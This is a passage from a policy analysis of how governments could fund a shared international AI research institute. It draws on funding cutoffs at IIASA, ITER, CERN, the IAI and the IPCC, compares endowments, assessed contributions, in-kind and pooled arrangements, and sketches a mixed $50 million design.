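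Private academies also offered replacement funding after the United States and Britain left UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, in the mid-1980s. The loss of their contributions led UNESCO to cut its grant to an international science council by nearly half, to $329,000, according to The Scientist's *Funding Crunch, Politics Plague Science Council*. The council's budget was about $2 million, so it lost roughly 15% of its income, even though neither government had a dispute with the council. The American academy offered $148,500 and the Royal Society a similar amount, which together would have almost filled the gap.

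### Congress cuts the payment for ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven members, including the European Union, are building in the south of France. The United States agreed to contribute about an eleventh of the construction, mostly by supplying components. Its total commitment was $1.1 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *US suspends financial participation in Iter*, and the Bush administration asked Congress for $160 million in fiscal 2008 to start buying parts.

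Congress approved $10.7 million for supporting research but nothing for the American contribution to the project. It also barred the Department of Energy from making up the difference with money from other fusion programmes, AIP reported. The United States therefore lost its whole construction budget for the year but remained a full member.

The cut came at the last minute, in a bill that President Bush signed nearly three months into the fiscal year, according to Physics Today's *Increased funding for physical sciences evaporates after budget showdown*. It had little to do with ITER. The White House and the Democrats in Congress were fighting over total spending, and negotiators needed cuts to reach the level Bush demanded. High priority at home did not protect the project, which the Department of Energy's science office had ranked first in its twenty-year plan for new facilities.

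American officials told ITER that they still intended to meet their obligations, and they kept attending its advisory committees. But the American team struggled to keep even a minimal staff, according to *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (2009). In February 2009, negotiators in Congress agreed on $124 million for fiscal 2009, nearly five months after the fiscal year began.

US funding for ITER became uncertain again a decade later. The government cut its payment from a planned $105 million to $50 million in 2017 and planned to pay $63 million the next year, but Congress raised that to $122 million, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. budget bill doubles funding for ITER nuclear fusion project*. ITER's director-general said the increase meant the project would not have to announce delays.

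Because the American contribution was largely in kind, the 2008 cut mostly hit American staff and suppliers, and ITER could still pay its own employees. An AI institute might suffer more from the same cut if the partner had promised computing time, because researchers can't easily make up a year without computers, whereas ITER can still install a reactor part that arrives a year late.

### CERN ends its cooperation with Russia

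CERN itself chose to give up Russia's money. It suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). In December 2023 its council decided to let the cooperation agreement with Russia lapse. CERN (2023) explained that such agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' written notice. The agreement ended on 30 November 2024, which gave the Russian institutes almost a year's notice and CERN the same time to plan for the lost payments.

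Russia had been paying about 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, or 4.5% of the running costs of the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, and had promised another 40 million francs for the collider's upgrade. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that other members would cover the yearly payment and CERN would cover the missing upgrade money. A CERN spokesman expected no delay. About 500 scientists could be affected, and their expertise may have been harder to replace than the money.

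Russia had never been a full member, and losing its contribution cost CERN about 0.2% of a yearly budget of more than 1.2 billion francs. Germany, the largest contributor, pays around €220 million a year, according to heise online's *CERN*. That is roughly a sixth of the budget and about ninety times what Russia paid. CERN's calm response is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a major member left or the council had to exclude one.

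CERN did keep working with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, and that decision remains controversial. The institute is an intergovernmental laboratory, so it isn't legally Russian. That status seems to have given it some protection when Russia became an outcast, though CERN's council could still have ended the cooperation.

### Sixty-six withdrawals in one day

On 7 January 2026 President Trump told American agencies to withdraw the United States from 66 international bodies as soon as possible. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists 35 organisations outside the United Nations and 31 inside it. They include the IPCC, the United Nations University and the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research (IAI), which funds and coordinates environmental research in the Americas.

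The IAI told its members about the memorandum the day after it was issued (IAI, 2026). The institute's founding agreement lets a member leave six months after giving written notice to the Organization of American States, so the United States could leave in July 2026 at the earliest.

The US stopped paying for research eight months before it announced that it was leaving, so a six-month notice period was little help. At the institute's meeting in May 2025, officials said that money from the US National Science Foundation had not arrived because of budget cuts and changed priorities. Six international research teams, with scientists from countries such as Ecuador, Peru and Panama, had already won funding and were waiting for it. The institute had also invited 49 teams to submit full proposals in another competition, according to IAI's *Report of the 33rd meeting of the Conference of the Parties*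 (2025). It asked the other members to look for national money for these teams and approached philanthropists.

The American share of the institute's core budget doesn't appear to be public. The budget was $1.68 million, and three-quarters of it went to salaries and benefits, according to IAI's *Core Budget and Country Contributions for FY 2025-2026* (2025). Late or missing payments from some members were already putting the office under pressure. Because most of the budget goes to staff, the institute would have to start dismissing people soon after losing any large contribution.

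Other bodies had the same experience. In August 2025 the American government cut $521 million from its contributions to international organisations, according to the French research institute IDDRI. Five months later, three of the bodies that lost money, including the Pan American Institute of Geography and History, were on the list of organisations it was withdrawing from.

The United States gave the IPCC around $1.8 million in 2024, far more than any other contributor, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. That was about a fifth of the panel's operating budget of roughly $9 million. All contributions are voluntary, so the United States didn't have to warn the panel that it would stop paying.

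The panel has drawn on its reserve since then. IPCC (2026) reported that in 2025 it spent 6.9 million Swiss francs and received 3.8 million, and its cash fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million. At that rate the money would last until about autumn 2030. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reported that the panel's chair, Jim Skea, expected to have enough for the reports planned up to 2029, except in some of the worst cases.

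The IPCC's reserve equals about two years of its spending, which is four times what the $100 million institute had relative to its budget. The IPCC also runs no laboratory, and unpaid scientists write its reports. But a smaller fund will still hurt developing countries, because most of the money pays for their people to attend meetings, while richer countries can pay for their own scientists. The Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia Pacific* warns that developing countries' participation will shrink first.

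Other governments promised to give more when Trump cut off US funding for the IPCC in 2017. According to Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (April 2026), there was room for European countries and China to play larger roles. But low payments by mid-2026 suggest that they hadn't yet filled the gap.

| Case | Size of the loss | Notice | Who covered it |
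|---|---|---|---|
| US and IIASA, 1982 | About a third of dues before fundraising, about 14% after | About 9 months | Private American donors, in part |
| US and ITER, fiscal 2008 | The whole US construction budget for the year ($160 million requested) | None | Nobody; Congress voted $124 million for 2009 |
| CERN and Russia, 2024 | About 0.2% of CERN's budget | Almost a year | CERN and its members |
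| US and IAI, 2025–26 | Not public | 6 months by treaty, but research money stopped earlier | Nobody known |
| US and IPCC, 2025–26 | About a fifth of the budget | None | The IPCC's reserve |

The United States was the partner that stopped paying in four of these five cases. This is partly because American payments are large and well documented, so it doesn't prove that other governments are more reliable. But the National Science Foundation made the American payments to both IIASA and the IAI, and it would have been the main American funder of MAIRI. A government invited to join MAIRI could reasonably have asked why the United States would keep paying this time.

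### How far does an endowment protect?

If the largest partner in the $100 million institute had put $1 billion into an endowment at the start, a 4% payout would have replaced its yearly $40 million, and the institute would have lost no income when that partner left. But $1 billion is about two and a half times what the United Nations University's fund holds after half a century.

A smaller endowment could still keep the institute open. At 4%, $250 million yields $10 million a year, which together with the other partners' $60 million would just cover the fixed costs. The institute would have no money for projects, but it would have time to look for some without emptying its reserve.

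The United Nations University was on Trump's list. The United States had paid nothing into the university's endowment by 1997, so the memorandum probably did not affect the income that the institutes in Tokyo and Helsinki draw from it. Those institutes may have lost American project grants, but the United States could not take back the capital that Japan and Finland had given.

This protection depends on where the endowment is held and who holds it. Wallsten wants an endowed AI policy institution to be far from any political capital, but its shares and bank accounts would still be under some country's law. Even a state's own money isn't safe abroad in a serious conflict, as Western governments showed in 2022 when they froze the Russian central bank's reserves. A research endowment is a much less likely target. But if it were held in the host country and the host fell out with a partner, the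 host's courts and sanctions officials would decide what the institute could pay that partner's researchers.

Israeli state institutions hold the capital of the US–Israel Binational Science Foundation, and the two countries, as close allies, have accepted this arrangement. Ten governments that trusted each other less would probably argue about who should hold the money before they paid any in.

An endowment also doesn't stop governments from changing the political terms. For decades the US–Israel foundations could not fund projects in territories Israel had controlled since 1967. The two governments removed this limit in October 2020. In June 2023 the Biden administration reversed that decision because it considered scientific cooperation in those areas inconsistent with American foreign policy, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. It isn't clear whether the Trump administration has kept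 the 2023 policy.

The change mainly affected Ariel University, in a West Bank settlement, which had received five grants after the limit ended. The State Department did not say whether it would stop current grants. The foundations' capital stayed in place throughout, but researchers at one university gained and then lost eligibility for the money within three years because the government in Washington changed.

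Excluding a member would be harder for an endowed institute than it was for CERN. Russia paid its contributions to the experiments each year, so CERN could end the arrangement by letting an agreement expire. If Russia had put capital into a CERN endowment, the council would have had to either keep an expelled government's money or return it to a country at war. Sanctions might have made returning it illegal, and Russia might have sued if CERN kept it. Contributions of equipment raise fewer such problems. Russia began contributing to the Large Hadron Collider itself under a 1996 agreement, according to CERN's *Russian Federation*, and parts already built into the accelerator can keep working after the partner leaves.

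### When the largest payer stays

A dominant partner can also cause a shortfall without leaving. Suppose the partner that pays $40 million of the institute's $100 million income stays but earmarks all of its money for projects. Total income is unchanged, but only $60 million can go towards fixed costs of $70 million. Unless the partner lets the institute charge some overheads to its projects, the institute is $10 million short, the same as if the partner had left.

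The director can cover the shortfall by moving permanent staff onto the earmarked projects. This balances the accounts, but it also lets the largest payer decide, without a vote, what a large part of the institute works on.

Something like this happened at IIASA after 1984, when the American government allowed payments again. It would support only individual projects, and it reviewed each for consistency with its foreign and security policies. In October 1985 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked for $500,000 for six projects, and the National Security Council turned it down a year and a half later. Later proposals did better, but each review took fourteen or fifteen months, so long that a project on current AI models would often be out of date by the time it was approved.

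Earmarking spreads for the same reason as non-payment. McDonald writes that other members envied the Americans for paying less and choosing their favourite projects, and would have liked to do the same. If all five partners of the $100 million institute earmarked their payments, the director would have money for five sets of projects but none for the building.

In 1989 the American Academy told the government that it would give up the IIASA membership unless Washington paid full dues. President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States should take part again. His administration still refused to pay ordinary dues, but it was willing to fund a research programme that gave priority to global environmental change and the economic restructuring of formerly communist countries. As officials became confident that IIASA would build its work around these subjects, the academy came to expect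 the money.

The United States had evidently kept its influence over the research despite withholding its money for seven years. Withholding it may even have helped, because an institute that badly wants a partner back will listen to its requests. But the other members may have wanted the same programme. Climate change was becoming a major subject everywhere, and no member needed pressure to study Eastern Europe's economies in 1990.

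The IAI also depended on its American partner in a less obvious way. In 2019 its members agreed to align its research closely with competitions run by the Belmont Forum, an international group of research funders, and American money then paid for Latin American scientists to take part. Nobody seems to have forced this on the members, but when the National Science Foundation stopped paying, the competitions that the institute had built its programme around were at risk.

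The same partner also did much of the financial oversight. The IAI's finance committee is open to every member country, but in early 2025 its only members were one person from the United States and the institute's finance officer, according to the IAI's *Report of the Financial and Administrative Committee (FAC)* (2025). The committee reviewed the budget, staff pay and the scale of members' contributions. Presumably the other countries were content to leave this work to the Americans. This gave the United States a great deal of say over the institute's money, and when it left, the committee lost its only national member.

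The cases of IIASA and the IAI suggest that an endowment would remove only one source of a partner's influence, its power to stop paying. Before IIASA opened, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the Americans would choose the director and the Soviets would choose the chairman of the council. Neither government would have needed to make yearly payments to keep those rights. These are only two cases, though, and neither shows what the institute would have studied with different funding.

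## Which funding arrangement would suit a shared AI institute?

Governments rarely fully fund an endowment, and they can stop yearly payments much faster than a laboratory can scale down. A shared AI institute would therefore probably need a mix of arrangements, each covering the costs it suits. International bodies have used the main alternatives for years, so their rules are a good place to start.

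### Contributions based on national income

CERN's members pay assessed contributions roughly in proportion to national income, under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Each country's share is based on its average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. Net national income is roughly what a country's residents earn in a year, minus the wear on its buildings and machines. CERN also subtracts indirect taxes, such as sales taxes, and adds subsidies.

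CERN's *2026 annual contributions* lists a bill of 1.23 billion Swiss francs, shared by 25 members. Germany pays 20.4%, Britain 15.1% and France 13.0%, while Estonia pays 0.17%, or about 2.1 million francs. Countries that want less than full membership can become associates. India pays 18.9 million francs as an associate, and Croatia and Lithuania pay 1 million each. A government can estimate its bill from public statistics before it applies to CERN, which it could not do under the Stanford plan for MAIRI.

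CERN's income from national contributions is steady but grows slowly. Germany's share in 2024 was 258 million Swiss francs, or 21.1% of the total, according to CERN's *2024 annual contributions*. The total was therefore about 1.22 billion francs, and it rose by less than 1% in two years. Growth that slow would hardly cover pay rises at an AI institute, let alone the increasing cost of training leading models.

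A formula like CERN's would also make MAIRI depend heavily on the United States. It would owe about 55% of the budget, because its economy is larger than the combined economies of the nine possible partners that Zhang and colleagues named. CERN's council may cap any member's share of a programme. If MAIRI's members capped the American share at 30%, the partners' combined share would rise from 45% to 70%, and each partner's contribution would increase by more than half.

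### Paying in parts

The European Union, as host, covers 45.6% of the cost of building the ITER reactor, and the other six members cover 9.1% each, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Members*. About nine-tenths of these contributions arrive as finished components, systems or buildings rather than cash. Each member has its own agency, which hires staff and places orders with industry. Every member receives all the scientific results.

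Governments like this because it comes close to guaranteeing a fair return. Under American law, the share of ITER's high-technology components that US companies make must at least match the US share of the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). Congress also insisted that the United States not pay for overruns on components made in other member countries.

The project's members first expected to finish construction in 2016 for $10 billion. They now plan to begin research in 2034 and run the reactor on its full fusion fuel in 2039. The Congressional Research Service puts the extra cost at $10.4 billion.

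Some of ITER's difficulties come from members paying in kind. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2007) warned that ITER would have to test parts from different countries and fit them together very precisely, and that managers would need consensus before critical decisions. Nearly a decade later, reviewers found that trust between the central organisation and the national agencies was "still not deep", according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats*. In 2024 ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, would not give a total cost because of the "complexity" of in-kind funding (Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*).

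But a reactor that one government bought from one supplier might have had many of the same problems. ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes these problems to the pandemic, components that nobody had built before, faults in design and manufacturing, and overly optimistic planning. Barabaschi's *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (2025) reports "unprecedented schedule and cost efficiency" over the previous two years, though as the project's head he has reason to be positive.

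Paying in kind also leaves the giver with the risk of rising costs, because it has promised a component rather than a sum of money. The Department of Energy's estimate for the American part of ITER grew by almost $3 billion between 2006 and 2014, and its completion date slipped by 20 years, according to GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014). An endowment avoids this risk because a government knows its total contribution on the day it pays.

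Smaller projects need a lot of coordination too. Members of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, provided half of its construction in kind. Prat (2012), who coordinated these contributions, counted 77 of them from 21 institutes, with 600 milestones to track.

Computing time should be easier to donate than magnets. Hours on Finnish and Canadian chips can be used separately, so a late donation delays only the researchers who were going to use it. Such donations work for small experiments and for testing existing models. But a large training run needs thousands of chips working closely together, usually in one place, and five governments that each offered a fifth of the chips in their own country would not be providing the same thing.

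### Pledging every few years

Donors to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria make pledges every three years. They pledged $15.7 billion in the round that began in 2022. At the next summit, in November 2025, they pledged $11.34 billion against a target of $18 billion.

Between rounds, the fund can plan with more confidence than an institute that has to ask for money every year. But when a round goes badly, many donors cut at once, and in this case the total fell by 28%. Even a good round doesn't guarantee that donors will pay on time. In 2025 the fund cut $1.43 billion from grants it had already agreed because it no longer expected to receive all the pledged money in time.

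For most of the fund's history, American law limited the US contribution to a third of the total. In practice this was a matching offer, since every $2 from other donors allowed the United States to give another $1. A shared AI institute could use the same rule to encourage partners to contribute, but if one cut its payment, the American payment would fall too. BARD seems to have had this problem with matched supplements.

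A replenishment suits computing hardware better than it suits salaries. AI chips last about four years, so members could meet every four years to decide what to buy next. If compute had become more expensive or more useful, they could pledge more without rewriting a formula. A researcher with a family and a mortgage would not want a job that depended on members renewing their pledges at each meeting.

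### One pot or several

Governments that only want to give grants can pool their money, as Britain and its partners do in the Alignment Project, or keep it in separate national funds, as the NSF–BSF programme does. Pooled money goes to the proposals that reviewers judge best, whichever country they come from, while with separate funds each government pays only its own researchers.

Suppose three countries each set aside $4 million for grants of $1 million, and seven of the twelve best proposals come from country A, three from B and two from C. A common pot would pay for all twelve, but separate national pots would pay for only nine, because A would run out of money after four. B and C would then have to fund weaker proposals or leave $3 million unspent. The problem is worse if every project needs scientists from two countries, because once A's money runs out, its scientists' partners in B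 and C can't go ahead either.

Governments still often prefer national pots, because they can promise their parliaments that no money will go abroad. They do sometimes pay into a common pot. Canada contributed €99.3 million to join Horizon Europe, according to CFG, but its researchers could then compete for the programme's grants.

A laboratory can't run on national pots alone, because no country's pot would pay for shared costs such as the building. National pots would work well for visiting researchers, whose own governments could cover their salaries and travel.

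### EU joint undertakings

A joint undertaking is a legal form, and its members can fund it in any of these ways. EU ministers can create one under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The EU set up eleven in 2021 with €10 billion from Horizon Europe, which private partners were to match in cash or in kind, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

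CFG prefers a joint undertaking for its CERN for AI because it would be quick to set up and can take money from the EU, national governments and companies, develop commercial products, and set its own pay. Control over pay matters because public salary scales make it hard to hire AI researchers. But joint undertakings don't always use this freedom. EuroHPC adopted restrictive hiring rules, and CFG cites EU auditors who found that it had recruited only 21 more people, for a total of 36.

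Countries outside the EU can join, but their membership depends on their wider relations with it. Britain took part in ITER through Euratom, the European nuclear community, and stopped after Brexit took it out of Euratom. Switzerland took part through the same European programmes until 2020 and rejoined only on 1 January 2026, according to the ITER Organization. Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which CFG wants as founders, might reasonably ask for a separate treaty, even if it took longer, so that a dispute with the EU over trade or fishing could not end their membership.

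### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Ease of joining | Predictability | Funder's control after joining | Ability to grow with compute costs | Damage if one member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | Hard: large payment, special approval | High, apart from market falls | Low: board votes only | Poor | Small |
| Assessed contributions | Moderate: treaty and yearly budget | High while members pay | Moderate | Slow | Large if the member pays a big share |
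| In-kind shares | Fairly easy: money stays at home | Low on timing and cost | High over its own part | Fair, if members absorb the cost | A missing part can delay everyone |
| Replenishment | Easy: any amount | Good for 3–4 years | High at each round | Good, if donors are willing | Large at the next round |
| Common pot of grants | Moderate: money may go abroad | Depends on the pledges | Moderate | Poor for large machines | Fewer grants |
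| National pots | Easy | Low: each budget can change | High | Poor for large machines | Joint projects with that country stop |
| Joint undertaking | Easy for EU members, harder for others | Good within an EU budget period | Shared with the EU | Good, if the EU and members agree | Moderate: EU money remains |

The ratings are judgements based on a few cases, and a well-written agreement could improve several of them. No arrangement both protects the institute well and keeps up with rising compute costs. Money that governments can't take back tends to be a fixed sum, while funding that can grow usually requires a new decision, at which point a government can refuse.

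### What to put in the founding agreement

Members can promise to stay for a minimum period. CERN barred withdrawals only until its Convention had been in force for seven years, in 1961, although CFG says countries commit to it for at least seven years. A member can now leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, so the other members have between one and two years to prepare. CERN's council may also set a minimum period for a particular programme, but must then limit what the programme can spend in that time. This seems a fair exchange for a new AI institute to copy, because a finance ministry will accept a long commitment more readily if it knows the maximum cost.

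ITER's members accepted stricter terms in the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). No member could give notice of withdrawal for the first ten years, and the host may not withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its full share of construction costs, and one that leaves while the reactor is operating must also pay its share of dismantling it. An AI institute could require a departing member to keep paying towards any computing contract signed during its membership until that contract ends.

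Nobody can force a legislature to pay, as Congress showed in 2008 when it approved no money for ITER's construction. So the agreement also needs penalties that the institute can apply by itself. At CERN, a country loses its vote when it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined. A member that stopped paying would keep its vote for two full years, which an AI institute could shorten to one.

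Votes can also depend on how much each member pays. When ITER's members can't reach consensus, they weight their votes by contribution, although the total budget and the choice of director-general need unanimity. CERN gives each country one vote on its council. But according to CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010), its finance committee could recommend the scale of contributions only if supporters made up two-thirds of the members and paid at least 51% of the total. On the 2026 figures, Germany, Britain and France could block a recommendation with the help of one more country, even one that pays as little as Slovakia's 0.53%. This protects the main funders while leaving small members an equal say on most other matters.

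Capping each member's share of the yearly budget limits the damage when a large member leaves. If 70% of the budget goes to costs that the institute can't cut quickly, no member should pay more than 30%, so that the others can still cover those costs if one leaves. A reserve then gives the institute time to cut projects gradually. CERN's council can set up working capital funds for such purposes. A new institute could build its reserve by asking each country for an extra half-year's contribution when it joins.

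Compute is the easiest benefit to reserve for members, because the institute decides who may log in to its machines, while anyone can read a published paper. LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, already works partly like this, since half of its capacity goes to consortium countries in proportion to what they paid. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people use it, whereas the cost of running it rises with the number of users. Members could therefore share the cost of training and each pay for their own use, so that small countries would not have to subsidise large countries' use.

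### Pledges that bind only if everyone signs

An all-or-nothing pledge can overcome free-riding before an institute opens. In the earlier example, country A values each dollar of research at $0.80, B at $0.40 and C at $0.30. If the three countries want an institute that costs $3, A could pledge $1.50, B $1.00 and C $0.50.

| Country | Payment | Value of the $3 institute | Net gain if all pay | Net gain if it alone refuses and the others still pay |
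|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.50 | $2.40 | $0.90 | $1.20 |
| B | $1.00 | $1.20 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| C | $0.50 | $0.90 | $0.40 | $0.75 |

With ordinary pledges, each of the three countries does better by refusing to contribute and letting the other two build a smaller institute. If nobody has to pay unless all three sign, a country that refuses gets no institute, so all three should sign. Each then gains more than it pays, though none would have built the institute alone.

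The pledge fails if B and C expect A to go ahead anyway. Once A is the host, each dollar spent on the institute is worth $1.10 to it, so it would gain $0.30 by paying the whole $3. B gains a certain $0.20 if it signs, or $1.20 if it refuses and A builds the institute alone. B should therefore refuse if it thinks the chance of A doing so is above about 17%. C has a better deal, so it should refuse only if it puts the chance above 44%.

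Splitting the cost in proportion to the gains would help. A would pay $1.60, B $0.80 and C $0.60, and B and C would both sign if they thought the chance of A building anyway was below one in three. Keeping most of the benefits for members would help more. If outsiders got only a tenth of the value, B would gain just $0.12 by free riding, so it would rather pay $1.00 for a net gain of $0.20, even if A were certain to build.

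The host could also make its threat not to go ahead alone more believable. Its parliament could release the money only after the partners had signed, as Norway did with its conditions for the tropical forest fund. Or the founders could choose a small host. CERN is in Switzerland, which pays only 3.8% of the budget, and nobody in 1953 could have expected the Swiss to build it alone. MAIRI's planners, by contrast, chose the country most able to go ahead alone.

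Real agreements differ in how many governments must join before they take effect. ITER's agreement needed all seven members and took effect eleven months after they signed it. CERN's Convention needed seven states, including Switzerland, that together covered at least 75% of the contributions, and it took effect about fifteen months after it opened for signature. Requiring every government to join gives each one a veto, which it can use to bargain for better terms. A 75% rule avoids this but lets some countries wait. In the three-country example, A and B would cover 83% of the cost, so C could stay out and still benefit.

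CERN's founders reduced the incentive to delay joining by making countries that joined after 1954 contribute towards what the members had already spent on construction. These payments reduced the other members' bills. An institute that rents its computers will have little construction to charge for, but it could ask late joiners to pay into the endowment.

### A mixed design for a $50 million institute

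Consider an institute with five members and a budget of $50 million a year. It spends $5 million on 25 core researchers at $200,000 each, $20 million on other staff, buildings, fellowships and administration, and $25 million on compute.

An endowment pays for the core researchers. If it earns 4% a year after inflation and salaries rise 1% a year faster than prices, the endowment must be $167 million. Assessed contributions cover the $20 million for operations. Members pledge their support for computing four years at a time, as cash or computing time.

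If costs were split by income alone, the host would pay half of every bill, and the partners would pay 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The agreement caps the host's share of operations at 30% because the institute would need that money every year. The host's contribution to the endowment needs no cap because the host can't take that money back, so it pays $100 million of the $167 million. It also pays 40% of the compute costs.

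| Member | Endowment, paid once | Operations, per year | Compute, per year for four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | $100.0 million | $6.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Largest partner | $26.8 million | $5.6 million | $6.0 million |
| Second partner | $20.1 million | $4.2 million | $4.5 million |
| Third partner | $13.4 million | $2.8 million | $3.0 million |
| Smallest partner | $6.7 million | $1.4 million | $1.5 million |
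| Total | $167.0 million | $20.0 million | $25.0 million |

Each member also pays half a year's operating contribution into a $10 million reserve. Over the first four years, the smallest partner would pay about $19 million in total and the host $167 million.

If the host stops paying altogether, the institute keeps $34 million a year, and the endowment still pays the core researchers. The partners' $14 million covers the 70% of operating costs that the institute can't cut quickly. The reserve can fund fellowships and other flexible spending for 20 months, while spending on compute falls from $25 million to $15 million. If the host had instead paid half of the whole budget each year, the institute would have had only $25 million left, $19 million of it already committed to people and buildings.

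A member that gives computing time should get credit for it at the rental price when the institute uses it. Otherwise a government could promise a thousand new chips, deliver them three years late and still claim credit at the original price. The institute should also be able to refuse time on machines its researchers don't want. At October 2026 prices, the full $25 million would rent about 1,040 H100 chips for a year.

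Each government would commit to all three kinds of payment at once. The agreement would take effect only when the host and enough partners had signed to cover a set share of the first four years' funding. If that share were 75%, the largest partner might wait, because the institute could open without it once the other three had signed. An 80% share would require the largest partner to sign before the institute could open.

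### The case against it

The most serious objection is that governments would take too long to agree. ITER was launched in 1985, according to *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (Nuclear News, 2022), but its founding agreement didn't take effect until 2007. CERN was set up much faster, but that still took about two years and seven months from the first agreement in February 1952. At the rate Abecassis and colleagues projected, the cost of a leading training run would rise about tenfold in that time, so any compute budget that ministers agreed at the start would be far too small by the end.

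Countries that can use a joint undertaking might cut the wait to less than a year. Other governments could start with a temporary body, as CERN's founders did in 1952 with a planning council that took contributions in money or in kind. But if the host paid for a temporary institute and it went well, the partners would conclude that the host would never close it, and the all-or-nothing pledge would no longer be credible. The host would have to set a closing date and be prepared to keep to it. A government in a hurry might sensibly pay for the institute itself and accept some free-riding.

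A permanent endowment is also an expensive way to employ 25 people. The same $167 million in a sinking fund, spent down over 15 years, would pay about $15 million a year, three times as much as the endowment. Founders who think the next decade of AI research will matter far more than the one after it should prefer the sinking fund. A permanent endowment makes sense mainly for founders who want the institute to outlast the current excitement about AI, or who don't trust later governments to renew its funding.

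Some treasuries couldn't accept this design. British rules would bar a department from endowing the institute if the institute then asked it for yearly money, as it would under this design. The founders could let such a member pay its share of the core salaries each year instead of contributing to the endowment. For the largest partner, this would be about $0.8 million in the first year, rather than $26.8 million at the start. If several members chose this, the institute would depend on yearly budgets to pay most of its staff, despite having an endowment.

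Three kinds of payment also require three negotiations, and accountants to value donated computing time. Taking all compute contributions in cash might be simpler for an institute of this size, though some governments would then give less because the money would leave the country. Renting machines is also risky if they belong to companies in a country outside the group. Abecassis and colleagues accept renting as a way to begin but warn that it creates substantial vulnerabilities over time.

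Finally, the design doesn't scale up well. It protects staff and buildings, which are half of a $50 million institute's budget but a much smaller part of the budget of a laboratory that trains frontier models. Most of the money for CFG's CERN for AI would go into data centres. An endowment for its core researchers would be cheap by comparison and might be worth having. But if members failed to agree on the next round of hardware, the researchers would keep their jobs without having competitive machines.
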